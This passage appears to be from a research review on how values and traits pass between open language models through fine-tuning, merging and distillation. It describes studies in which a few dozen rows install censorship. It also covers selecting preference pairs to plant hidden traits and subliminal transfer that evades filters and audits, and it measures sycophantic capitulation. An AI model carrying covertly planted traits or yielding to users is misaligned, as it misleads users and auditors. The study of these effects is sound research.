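| Topic | Training to support: Llama | Training to support: Qwen | Training to oppose: Llama | Training to oppose: Qwen |
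|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Abortion | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Climate change action | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Average of 11 topics | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

Each number is the rise in the share of answers with the stance the training favoured. The two models moved about equally far when the ranked answers favoured support. When the answers favoured opposition, Qwen moved less than half as far as Llama on average, and hardly at all on climate. Qwen's pretraining or how it learned from WildChat may explain the difference, but with one run for each model, it could partly be chance.

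This matters for a group that has to move its values to a new base model, as the persistence test requires. The group has reason to expect its training to shift the new model in the intended direction, since WildChat made both families more neutral and Alpaca made both more supportive. The size of the shift is less certain. If the group trained a Llama model to oppose something, kept the ranked answers and repeated the recipe on Qwen, it could get a much milder model and might not notice without measuring.

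### Which verdicts a model gives up under pressure

A model's values also depend on whether it keeps its position when the user objects. Huang and Cai (2026) study this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, using a far larger set of models, 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. A lineage is the path from a base model to one released model. Of the checkpoints, 504 come from pretraining, and the largest models have 70 billion parameters.

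Each trial begins with a short first-person moral account. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers ask whether the act was wrong or acceptable, and write the assistant's first verdict themselves. A simulated user then says that he is fairly confident of the opposite verdict, or asks "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark. The model gives a second verdict, and the researchers read off the probability that it has flipped. They run every account with each first verdict, so a model gets no credit for having started from the right one. Capitulation to a stated opinion is

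S = ½ × [sum over the two planted verdicts of (flip probability after an opposing opinion − flip probability after the neutral remark)].

The neutral remark is necessary because models sometimes change their verdict for no reason. At one point in its pretraining, OLMo-3 7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, changed its verdict after the neutral remark with probability 0.46.

Huang and Cai separate how much a model yields on average from where it yields. The second is a list of 240 numbers, one per account, which they call the item map. They then ask how well an earlier or related model predicts the map of a released one. A related model's answers without pressure already say something about which accounts are unstable, so they first make a prediction from those answers alone. Then they add the related model's own map and see how much of the remaining error goes away:

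I = 1 − (squared error with the map) / (squared error without it).

If the first prediction leaves a squared error of 100 and the second leaves 15, I is 0.85. The table gives the results for two sizes of Tülu-3, which the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The siblings, built on the same bases, are Meta's own assistant, Meta-Instruct, and Nous Research's Hermes-3.

| Model used for the prediction | Tülu-3 8B | Tülu-3 70B |
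|---|---|---|
| The shared Llama base | 3% | none |
| Tülu after supervised fine-tuning | 44% | 69% |
| Tülu after preference optimization | 85% | 98% |
| The most similar sibling | 19% (Meta-Instruct) | 44% (Hermes-3) |

The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because only a last round of reinforcement learning separates that checkpoint from the finished Tülu. The more useful figures are the 3% for the base and the 19% for the sibling, Meta's assistant. An auditor learns almost nothing about the finished model from which verdicts the base gives up under pressure, and not much more from which ones the sibling gives up. The sibling figure rises to 44% at 70 billion parameters, with a smaller rise between the two sizes of OLMo-3. Larger siblings may be more alike, but the measurements on Tülu-3 70B are also more reliable than those on the smaller model, which would raise the figure even if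 the siblings were no more alike.

The peanut account shows how far siblings can differ. The opposing opinion raises Hermes-3 8B's flip probability from 0.12 to 0.94, but Meta-Instruct 8B's only from 0.49 to 0.60. Huang and Cai chose this account because the two models differed so much on it, so it is an extreme case. They also used other models to pick the fifth of accounts on which Tülu-3 70B yields most. About 90% of the picks were right when they used its own previous training stage and about 50% when they used a sibling, compared with 20% for random picks. A safety test of one member of a model family is thus a poor guide to where another member will fail.

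Models that skip supervised fine-tuning are the exception. The Allen Institute trained five versions of OLMo-3 7B from the base model using only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of showing it example answers. For these versions, the base model predicted much of the final map.

| Reinforcement learning on | Plain speaker labels | The model's own chat format |
|---|---|---|
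| Mathematics | 94% | 76% |
| Code | 91% | 58% |
| General tasks | 81% | 20% |
| A mixture | 58% | 16% |
| Following instructions | 33% | 5% |

The columns differ in how the researchers formatted the conversation. In both formats, the versions trained on mathematics and code stayed close to the base, and the one trained on following instructions moved furthest away. This fits the idea that someone who trains a model only for a skill passes on the base developer's choices, at least where the training contains no example answers. The idea fits less well with WildChat and Alpaca, which also aim at a skill but are full of sentences someone else wrote.

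The researchers supply the first verdict in each trial and measure how easily a user can dislodge it, which is different from measuring the model's values. Two assistants could both think the peanut cookies wrong but behave differently in a long conversation, because one holds firm and the other gives way when a user disagrees. Models may inherit values from their base more readily than they inherit a tendency to yield. Huang and Cai also recorded the verdict each model reached by itself, and note that it can change sharply during pretraining even when later judgments remain similar to the base's.

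### A hundred sports teams

A third experiment started from a model already trained as an assistant. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one on 98 examples in which the assistant's favourite sports team came from a coastal American state, and the other on 99 in which it came from the American South. Every example asked the same question and gave a team's name as the answer. Terry expected the first model to become more liberal and the second more conservative, matching the stereotypes of people from those regions.

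He then asked the original model and both retrained models nine political questions, chosen in advance, with answers on a scale from 0 to 9. The original put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both retrained models spread their answers more widely, and their answers sometimes shifted by several points. The original rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency ICE at 5, while both retrained models often gave 0. On gay marriage, the original gave 9 with near certainty, while both retrained models occasionally gave 1.

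The two models answered most questions similarly instead of splitting as expected, and they showed no consistent partisan lean. Both supported gun rights more than the base model did, and both rated abortion highly. In terms of the divergence test, both models moved away from their base together, as Laufer and colleagues found for the labels on Hugging Face.

It is doubtful that these are political positions. Terry asked the models to explain their most surprising ratings, 50 times for each. Many explanations were incoherent, irrelevant or contrary to the rating, especially from the coastal model. One model that had rated gay marriage at 1 explained that "marriage equality is a basic human right", and another time said it should have answered 9. The original model almost always gave a coherent explanation, typically that an AI has no personal opinions. Terry suggests that the training may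 only have taught the models to express opinions where they used to decline, or that it damaged them and the spread is noise. The format of the data could produce such a spread even if the answers weren't political, because the training set pairs a single question with about a hundred different answers, all correct, which rewards a model for being unsure. A control model trained on a hundred equally short answers about something neutral, such as favourite colours, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

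Even so, the experiment qualifies the earlier prediction that derivatives stay closest to their base on subjects their makers did not train them on. Training on a hundred examples about sport seems to have disturbed the model's answers about politics. The base developer lost some control over the answers on ICE without anyone else gaining it.

### Evidence that pretraining decides more

A model's dispositions can also form before post-training. In most of the lineages that Huang and Cai measured, the model already capitulated to users by that point. Later training raised or lowered average capitulation, with a median change of 0.11 across 29 lineages. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 during a middle phase of pretraining, when the developer introduced data that contained instructions. In Apertus v1 8B, an openly documented model from a Swiss research project, it stayed low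 until supervised fine-tuning. The base developer's choice of pretraining data can therefore determine how compliant a model is before any downstream developer trains it further. Huang and Cai also cite Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), who found that internal directions linked to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model.

The most direct challenge comes from Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a study of cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists find in people. As the title indicates, they trace the biases to pretraining but allow that fine-tuning shifts them. Huang and Cai list the design as controlled cross-tuning, with four configurations and three random seeds for each. Cross-tuning means training different bases on each other's instruction data, so that some models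 share a base and others share a training set. If models that share a base resemble each other more than models that share a training set, pretraining is the stronger influence. Repeating each run with a new seed shows how much two models differ by chance.

This is compatible with the results on WildChat and Alpaca because the two studies address different questions. The invented figures below show the share of neutral answers from two base models, P and Q, each trained on two datasets, X and Y.

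| Model | Abortion | Gambling | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base P, set X | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Base P, set Y | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Base Q, set X | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Base Q, set Y | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A model's average neutrality depends only on its fine-tuning set, while the topics on which it is most neutral depend only on its base model. P is most neutral on abortion and Q on gambling, whichever set they are fine-tuned on. A researcher who tracks the level of neutrality on one topic would conclude that fine-tuning sets values, while one who compares neutrality across topics would conclude that pretraining does, and both would have measured correctly. Bhatia and colleagues track levels and leave the contribution of pretraining to future work.

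The distinction between levels and profiles does not explain the whole disagreement, because the item maps for yielding are also profiles, and the base predicted almost nothing about them. Part of the explanation may be that yielding to pressure and falling for a bias are different traits. The other part is the baseline. Before measuring what the base's map adds, Huang and Cai remove everything that answers given *without* pressure can predict. In the training routes they examined in detail, those answers alone accounted for 30% to 45% of the variation in the finished model's map. That share would include any pattern inherited from pretraining that is visible in ordinary answers. Jo and colleagues warned that a study of monoculture can define inheritance away by counting it as background. The 3% for the Llama base measures only what its map adds beyond the baseline, not the total that a finished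 model takes from its base.

A trace of inheritance remains after that subtraction. For some models, Huang and Cai also tested whether a sibling's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt, improved the prediction. For comparison, they repeated the test with eight unrelated models from other organisations. For OLMo-3 32B, a sibling's activations removed a further 26% of the error, while those of the unrelated models mostly removed no more than about 10%. Siblings thus seem to share something that unrelated models do not, even where their behaviour under pressure looks different. For the shared bases, the advantage over unrelated models was less certain.

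### What small models and short questionnaires leave open

None of the experiments used a model near the current frontier. Those in *Value Drifts* stop at 8 billion parameters, and most of the detailed figures come from models half that size, while the strongest open models have hundreds of billions or more. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues reporting that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models, which suggests the pattern may hold at larger scale. Size could also work against the plural layer. In OLMo-3 at 7 billion parameters, the user's stated opinion affected the second verdict more than the model's own view did, but at 32 billion the model's own view had the larger effect. If larger models hold their verdicts more firmly, a maker may need more data to replace them, though yielding to a user and learning from training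 are different processes.

The questionnaires are narrow as well. Terry used nine questions in one wording, and models can change their answers when the wording changes slightly. Huang and Cai used 240 English accounts with two possible verdicts. The 550 questions in *Value Drifts* are broader, but they ask for opinions, and the researchers cut answers off at 256 tokens. A model's stance on a topic does not necessarily predict its conduct, which is where its values matter for many users. An assistant may give a balanced paragraph on drug policy and still refuse to tell an adult how to take a legal drug more safely. The statistical intervals in the lineage study reflect variation between accounts, not between repeated training runs.

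The largest gap is in testing the weaker form of the concentration claim, that a base developer's choices persist wherever nobody downstream thinks to change them. The purpose-built pairs in *Value Drifts* covered the same 11 topics as the questions, so the large shifts under DPO occurred on subjects the training addressed. The sports experiment measured subjects outside its training data, but its results could reflect either changed views or lost coherence. A better test would be to train copies of one base on ranked answers about immigration only, in both directions and with several seeds, then ask them about debt, animals and the death penalty. Their answers could be compared with those of the base and of unrelated models of similar ability. If the copies agreed with the base on those other topics and the unrelated models did not, the weaker claim would have direct support.

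## What passes between models by merging and distillation

A maker can also take values from existing models by merging or distilling them. Both methods can make derivatives more alike than their makers' own training data would, and how much depends largely on whether the models share a base.

### Merging as addition

The usual method works with the changes that each fine-tune made. Write θ₀ for the base model's weights and θₜ for the weights of fine-tune t. Subtracting θ₀ from θₜ, number by number, gives the fine-tune's task vector, τₜ = θₜ − θ₀. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination*, give the standard formula for merging T fine-tunes of the same base:

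θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T).

The number λ sets how strongly the merge applies the changes. Some methods give each task vector its own λ. The table shows the calculation for two weights of an imaginary model with two fine-tunes, A and B.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Fine-tune A | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Fine-tune B | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A's change | +0.20 | 0 |
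| B's change | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| Merge with λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Merge with λ = 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.10 |

Only B changed the second weight, and a merge with λ at 1 keeps the whole change. A and B moved the first weight in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel. With λ at 0.5, the merge is the average of the two fine-tunes and keeps only half of B's change to the second weight. An average of ten fine-tunes would keep only a tenth of a change that one of them made alone. This dilution helps to explain why, as Qiu and colleagues report, simple averaging often damages performance badly. Newer methods are designed to preserve the important changes. TIES discards the smallest changes and resolves conflicts of sign, while DARE deletes most changes at random and enlarges the rest.

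The formula includes the base weights in full whatever the value of λ, so a merge keeps the base developer's value for any weight that no parent changed. The merged model's opinions are harder to predict, because a position on euthanasia, for example, depends on many weights at once.

Makers can choose the λ values by trial. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that generates 25 candidate merges, scores them, recombines the best and repeats this for seven rounds on a single consumer graphics card. In most of the experiments, 20 test questions were enough to guide the search. The experiments used mathematics and exam questions, but a maker could use the same method to score candidates on 20 questions about euthanasia. The resulting merge would reflect a value decision even though nobody wrote a training example for it, and the earlier estimate of value decisions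 on Hugging Face, which subtracted all merges, would have missed it.

### Why the parents need the same base

Adding and subtracting weights makes sense only if a given position in the weight tables has the same function in every model. Suppose one unit of a network responds to French and another to German, and a second network, trained from different starting weights, has them reversed. The two networks may be equally good, but their average has two units that each respond weakly to both languages. Fine-tunes of one base mostly avoid this problem because they start from the same weights and change them only a little.

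Mencattini and colleagues describe the condition in terms of a basin, a region of weight settings where a model can move from one good setting to another without passing through bad ones. They conclude that merging is feasible only when all the parents are fine-tunes of the same base, so they focused on descendants of Mistral 7B from many different makers on Hugging Face. Other researchers have tried to reorder the units of unrelated networks to line them up before averaging, but people don't ordinarily merge language models this way.

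Merging can spread one group's work to others within a model family. Mencattini and colleagues merged Italian, German and Dutch fine-tunes of Mistral with the original model. On a school science exam, the merged model beat each of its parents in that parent's language, and the Dutch score rose from 50% to 69%. The same method could not have added the Dutch fine-tune to a Llama model. Similarly, a standard merge can recombine any values that people have trained into Mistral's descendants, but it cannot import a position found only among Qwen's. Merging therefore adds variety within a family without increasing the number of base developers.

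A model's ancestry helps predict its ability. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) predicted how 2,934 public models would score on benchmarks, which measured ability rather than values. Accounting for which models were fine-tuned or merged from which others raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points.

### What happens to safety training in a merge

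Most evidence on the values of merged models concerns safety. An early worry was that one unsafe parent would make the merged model unsafe. One paper, cited in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025), is subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch". More recent experiments suggest that safety declines gradually and that developers can limit the loss.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports the effects of merging finished assistants, in steps, back towards their base models, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As the base's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell, then levelled off near the base's score, around 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly moved (60% to 62% for Qwen), so merging weakened the assistants' restraint without adding to their hazardous knowledge.

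The paper calls the raw base a "safety floor" and argues that a merge of a base and its assistant is always at least as safe as the base. The measurements fit this claim, but the formula for merging doesn't guarantee it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that intermediate mixtures often score higher than both parents on measures of human preference. Since a merge's scores can fall outside the range of its parents' scores, a merge could also be less safe than both.

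*AlignMerge* (2025) tests the more common case of a safety-trained model merged with specialists. Its method limits how far the merged model can drift from the safety-trained parent. In five model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, models merged this way produced less toxic text than models merged by six other methods, and lost little usefulness. The method's developers ran the comparison themselves, but their results suggest that ordinary merges lose some safety training that a more careful merge can keep.

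Most people agree about toxicity but disagree about abortion and religion, and none of these experiments tested a merged model on those two subjects. The dilution in the worked example would apply to any behaviour that one parent has and the others lack. A community that publishes a model with its own values should therefore not expect those values to survive when others merge it with several general-purpose fine-tunes.

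### Distillation across families

Distillation does not require a common base, or even weight tables of the same shape, because the student, the model in training, usually receives only text from the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers, discards poor ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The Llama models that became neutral on immigration after training on conversations with an OpenAI chatbot were distilled in this sense, though nobody had intended to transfer a position.

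Style passes easily between model families through distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes students built on eight base models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Mistral families and trained with three different teachers. On prompts outside their training, the students reproduced their own teacher's sentence patterns, even after the researchers removed formatting marks that might have identified the teacher. A Mistral model and a Qwen model with the same teacher can therefore share habits that neither got from its base model.

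### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

Distillation may transfer a teacher model's politics less readily than its style. In 2025 users noticed that R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, avoided questions about Chinese politics even when they ran it on their own machines. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) call this local censorship, a restriction particular to one developer's models, unlike the refusals that nearly all models share, such as refusing to help build a bomb.

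To study it, they needed prompts that R1 would censor and other models would answer. They took sensitive subjects from an archive of 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet and sorted them into 96 categories. GPT-4o wrote about a tenth of the questions, and the rest came from Reddit and Twitter. They then dropped every prompt that any of three other models (OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, and Llama 3 8B) flagged as unsafe, and kept those that R1 censored. This left 10,030 English prompts. R1 skipped its usual reasoning on 97.3% of them and gave a stock text in favour of the Chinese government, for example that Taiwan has always been part of China. It refused to answer the rest.

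DeepSeek had also released six smaller models, four based on Qwen models and two on Llama models, that it distilled from R1 with about 800,000 samples. Naseh and colleagues gave all six the same 10,030 prompts. The share of censored answers ranged from 0.15% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.30% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. That is about 15 to 30 prompts per model, mostly on the Tiananmen Square massacre. DeepSeek reported that the distilled models did well in mathematics and programming, so they had acquired much of R1's skill but almost none of its censorship.

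The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, and it censored 13.4% of the prompts. They had selected the prompts because R1 censored them, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between the two models. Still, R1's rate was probably higher partly because of what DeepSeek did after V3.

The students may not have picked up R1's censorship because the distillation samples contained hardly any answers about Chinese politics. The researchers think a few censored answers may have slipped in, which would explain the handful of refusals. The students also had different base models from R1, which may have kept the censorship from passing through unrelated data, a route by which traits can sometimes spread.

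### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt such as "You love owls." They then ask it to continue short lists of numbers and discard every reply that contains anything but numbers. A student with the same base model as the teacher trains on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings, it often names the owl.

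A toy model with two weights shows why a common base might matter. Suppose the numbers a model writes depend only on the sum of its weights, and its favourite animal depends only on the second weight. The teacher starts from a base with weights of 1 and 1, and the trait raises its second weight to 1.2, so its sum is 2.2. A student with the same base must raise its sum by 0.2 to match. Ordinary training splits this increase equally between the weights, giving 1.1 and 1.1, so the student picks up half the trait from data that contain no reference to it. A student from another base, with weights of 2 and 0.5, must lower its sum by 0.3 and ends at 1.85 and 0.35. Its numbers now match the teacher's, but its second weight has moved further from 1.2.

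Real networks are far more complicated, and follow-up studies in 2026 reach different conclusions about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA). In their tests it was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the text around the question. A student model that had acquired a preference for wolves named the wolf 50% of the time when the system prompt was the same as in training, and 13% when it was empty.

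Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about adapters. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks need larger adjustments. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the trait most strongly. A student trained with a rank-1 adapter on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher named the cat 87% of the time, against 3% after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. However, they chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer, which a model maker would not do. When they instead chose the rate that best fitted unseen lists, owl and dog preferences hardly passed at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activations that stands in for the system prompt. It also reports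 transfer under full fine-tuning, though less than with adapters.

These results still matter for derivatives, because adapters are cheap and popular and their makers often use a model to write the training data. If a Qwen model writes the examples for a Qwen adapter, it could pass on traits that nobody would find by reading the examples. An auditor who tests the derivative under a different system prompt could also miss them.

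### Does the base really have to match?

Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from 0 of 1,000 before training. Sharing a base with the teacher made a large difference in this comparison, though some of the preference also passed to the Llama student.

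Part of the difference may come from Llama itself. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, so a Llama student may be insensitive to such signals whichever model teaches it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) supports this reading. Its experiments passed traits, such as a preference for elephants, between checkpoints from different points in a model's pretraining. The strength of the teacher's signal and the responsiveness of the student, estimated separately, explained most of the variation in transfer. Testing the role of ancestry properly would require teachers from both families, each paired with students from both.

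Preferences cross model families more easily when the data contain ordinary language. In a variant called phantom transfer, a system prompt makes the teacher like something such as Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The teacher then answers everyday instructions, and filters remove every answer that refers to the subject, even subtly. The preference still passes to students, including those from other model families. Feng and colleagues found part of the reason in the case of Catholicism: about one in 200 of the filtered answers still contained related words such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". When they generated new answers and filtered them with a different judge, students named Catholicism about half as often.

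Someone who compiles ranked answers can also plant a preference without writing anything. Logit-linear selection scores each pair in an existing dataset by how much a hidden instruction s would tilt the teacher towards the preferred answer A over the rejected answer B:

w = [log p(A | s) − log p(B | s)] − [log p(A) − log p(B)].

If the teacher normally gives A and B equal probability, and the instruction makes A three times as likely as B, then w is ln 3, about 1.1. The compiler keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains the student on them. Feng and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for owls, with pairs from public datasets including HH-RLHF, which *Value Drifts* used for its ordinary preference training. The teacher and student were the same small model.

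R1 probably passed little or nothing to its students subliminally, since they came from the Qwen and Llama families. If DeepSeek had trained a student on V3's weights with the same 800,000 samples, some of the censorship might have transferred anyway. That experiment is worth running, because animal preferences are much simpler than a pattern of political avoidance and may transfer differently. Feng and colleagues give some reason to expect that more complex traits can transfer. In their tests, a habit of answering in French when a question contained a woman's name transferred through number lists, and a skill at counting letters transferred through answers to unrelated instructions.

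### Thirty examples about Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues then tested directly whether distillation *could* carry R1's censorship. They took 1,000 reasoning examples that other researchers had used to train strong students and added R1's censored answers to questions about Taiwan. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on the mixture for five passes and tested it on 200 unseen Taiwan prompts. With 30 censored examples, about 3% of the training data, the student censored its answers to 191 of them (95.5%).

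Ten examples were nearly as effective, and their wording mattered more than their variety.

| Ten added examples | Censored answers on unseen Taiwan prompts |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 82.0% |
| Chosen to cover ten different subtopics | 84.5% |
| All given the same one-sentence refusal | 98.5% |

The student lost little ability. It solved 406 of 500 mathematics problems after training with the 30 censored examples and 423 after training without them, and it did slightly better on graduate-level science questions when trained with them. But as the number of Taiwan examples grew, the student also censored more answers on other Chinese political subjects. On biology, chemistry and physics questions, it skipped its reasoning more often.

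The test may make censorship look easier to install than it is in general. The unseen prompts came from the set that R1 had censored, so they resembled the training prompts. The student was a Qwen model, and Qwen's own web chatbot shows similar avoidance, so a Llama student might have needed more examples. Reciting a fixed text is also easier to learn than defending a view in varied words. *Value Drifts* used about 860 ranked pairs per topic to turn models for or against immigration and abortion, but did not test how few would be enough.

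Even so, dozens of examples can replace a base model's answers on one subject, and those examples can come from a teacher in another family. This strengthens the technical side of the independence test, one topic at a time. A maker who wants a model to hold a value on a particular subject has to include it in the training data, because little of R1's politics came through in its six students, whose data were about other things. On subjects the data leave out, a teacher from the same family is most likely to influence a derivative's answers without anyone noticing.

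Because so few rows are needed to install a position, whoever compiles the data also has power over the models trained on it. Few model makers read every row of a public training set, and 30 rows among a thousand are easy to miss. A popular set that contained those rows would install the same position in derivatives of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

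## How far released models differ in practice

Experiments with retraining and distillation show how far a maker can move a model's values. Finding out how far makers have actually moved them requires comparing released models. Most of these comparisons measure general behaviour, such as how a model continues ordinary text, and only a few measure values.

### A scale for general distance

A language model gives every text a probability, and a standard way to compare two models is to measure how much their probabilities differ. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence expresses the difference in bits. A program that uses a model to compress text needs log₂(1/p) bits for a text to which the model gives probability p. If model P gives a sentence a probability of 1/8 and model Q gives it 1/32, a program that uses P needs 3 bits for the sentence and one that uses Q needs 5. The KL divergence is the average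 number of extra bits over the texts that P would write:

KL(P, Q) = average of log₂(P(x) / Q(x)) over texts x that P generates.

It is 0 when the two models give every text the same probability, and it has no upper limit. Dividing it by the length of the text gives bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one English letter.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated the divergence between many pairs of models. Each model scored the same 10,000 passages, averaging about 972 bytes, from the Pile, a large general collection of text. This produced a list of 10,000 numbers for each model, and after some averaging, the squared distance between two lists approximates the divergence. The method works even for models whose weight tables have different shapes.

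| Pair of models | Typical divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| One small model trained twice from different random starts | about 0.1 |
| A base model and a fine-tune of it (66 pairs) | 0.40 |
| A model and its 8-bit compressed copy | 0.44 |
| A model and its 4-bit compressed copy | 0.49 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

A "type" here is a line of models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral. The researchers estimate that the passages contain about 0.71 bits of information per byte, so 0.40 is not trivial. But a fine-tune is typically less than a fifth as far from its base as two random models are from each other. So ancestry matters a great deal on ordinary text, which fits the concentration claim.

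A quantized (compressed) copy ends up about as far from the original model as a fine-tune does. The shift also goes in almost the same direction for every model of a type. Among eight Llama 2 models, the average similarity between the shifts was 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Compression seems to add a uniform technical distortion. A divergence of 0.4 therefore doesn't show whether a derivative's maker changed something on purpose or only wanted a smaller file.

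The scale also allows a rough check on whether fine-tunes of the same base move in the same direction. Because the approximation uses squared distances, unrelated movements add up. Two fine-tunes that each moved 0.40 from the base in unrelated directions would be about 0.80 apart, whereas two that moved in the same direction would be closer to each other than to the base. The observed 0.95 for models of one type looks more like unrelated movement. Laufer and colleagues found the opposite for labels on Hugging Face, where models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Both results can be right, since makers may use the same software and licences for models that behave differently. The check is loose, however, because randomly chosen models of one type may not share a base, and they may differ in size as well as training.

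Kishino and colleagues drew their 66 pairs from models with a recorded parent, and they did not test how the distances change on other kinds of text, such as questions about values.

### A fingerprint that shifts after ten examples

In *LLM DNA* (2025), Wu, Zhao and colleagues compared the replies of 305 models from 153 organisations to 600 prompts from six standard tests of reading, common sense and knowledge. A separate program turned each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings got similar lists. The researchers joined each model's lists together and shortened the result with a random projection, a method that roughly preserves distances. They call the shortened list the model's DNA.

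Fine-tunes generally had fingerprints near those of their base models. Given 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face records as related and 83 random pairs, a classifier using the fingerprints told related from unrelated about 92% of the time on pairs it had not seen. Guessing that models from the same organisation are related was right 59% of the time. Fingerprints can also help fill gaps in repository records. The makers of Vicuna and Orca 2 state only that they started from a Llama model. Vicuna's fingerprint is close to those of the raw Llama models and Orca 2's to those of Llama's chat versions, which suggests that Vicuna was tuned from a raw model and Orca 2 from a chat version.

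Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on mathematics problems and measured how far its fingerprint moved. The distance from the original was 0.69 after 10 examples and 0.80 after 10,000, so most of the movement came from the first 10. The broad pattern of the fingerprint stayed recognisable, and the researchers describe the result as a change in local traits on top of inherited behaviour. A plausible explanation is that a few worked solutions were enough to change the layout and length of every reply, leaving little for later examples to change.

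In another of their tests, they replaced the questions with strings of a hundred random words, and the classifier did slightly better, at about 95%. Random words don't call for an opinion, so the fingerprint probably consists largely of habits such as phrasing, length and the way a model handles a confusing request. It is good evidence of ancestry, but it doesn't show whether a derivative shares its base's position on euthanasia.

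### Why a small distance can hide a changed opinion

General measures average over everything a model does, and contested questions are a tiny part of that. Suppose a base model answers "yes" 90% of the time when someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, and a derivative answers "no" 90% of the time. The divergence on that one answer is

0.9 × log₂ 9 + 0.1 × log₂(1/9) ≈ 2.5 bits.

Over a 972-byte passage, this comes to 0.0026 bits per byte. If one passage in a hundred contains such a question, the average falls to about 0.00003 bits per byte, roughly 1/15,000 of the typical gap between a base model and its fine-tune. A complete reversal of opinion would therefore be too small to notice on this measure. The Qwen student that learned to censor answers about Taiwan is a real example, since it lost little of its skill in mathematics.

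A large change in a model's fingerprint can also be misleading. Training a model to reply in short bullet points, or in Portuguese, would change its fingerprint a lot without necessarily changing its politics. The general distance between a derivative and its base is therefore weak evidence of whether the derivative kept the base's values, so researchers have to measure values directly.

### Value profiles before and after instruction tuning

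The largest direct comparison is *Do LLMs Have Values?*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026). It draws on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten kinds of human values, which include power, security, tradition, benevolence and self-direction. The researchers set each of 242 survey questions in 625 different backgrounds, which varied economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, and put all of the roughly 150,000 resulting queries to each of 106 models. Each answer raised or lowered the model's score on one or more of the ten values. These scores place each model in the same ten-dimensional space as about 95,000 human respondents.

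The researchers compared the raw and instruction-tuned versions of three models: Bloom 7B (a multilingual open model), Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In every case the tuned version gave more consistent answers and its average profile had moved, in a direction that depended on the model family. Tuning moved Qwen models almost straight towards the average human respondent. It moved early Llama models well off that line, and later ones less so. A tuned model's more consistent answers could still be far from the human average.

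Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the tuning recipe sets the direction more than the base model's design does. Their comparison can't establish this, because each family has its own base and its own recipe, and either could explain the difference. Separating the two requires training several bases on each other's data, as Itzhak and colleagues did for cognitive biases. The results do confirm that post-training matters for values, in line with the experiments in *Value Drifts*. But the pairs appear to be the developers' own base and post-trained releases, so the developers probably did the post-training themselves.

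### Different builders, similar profiles

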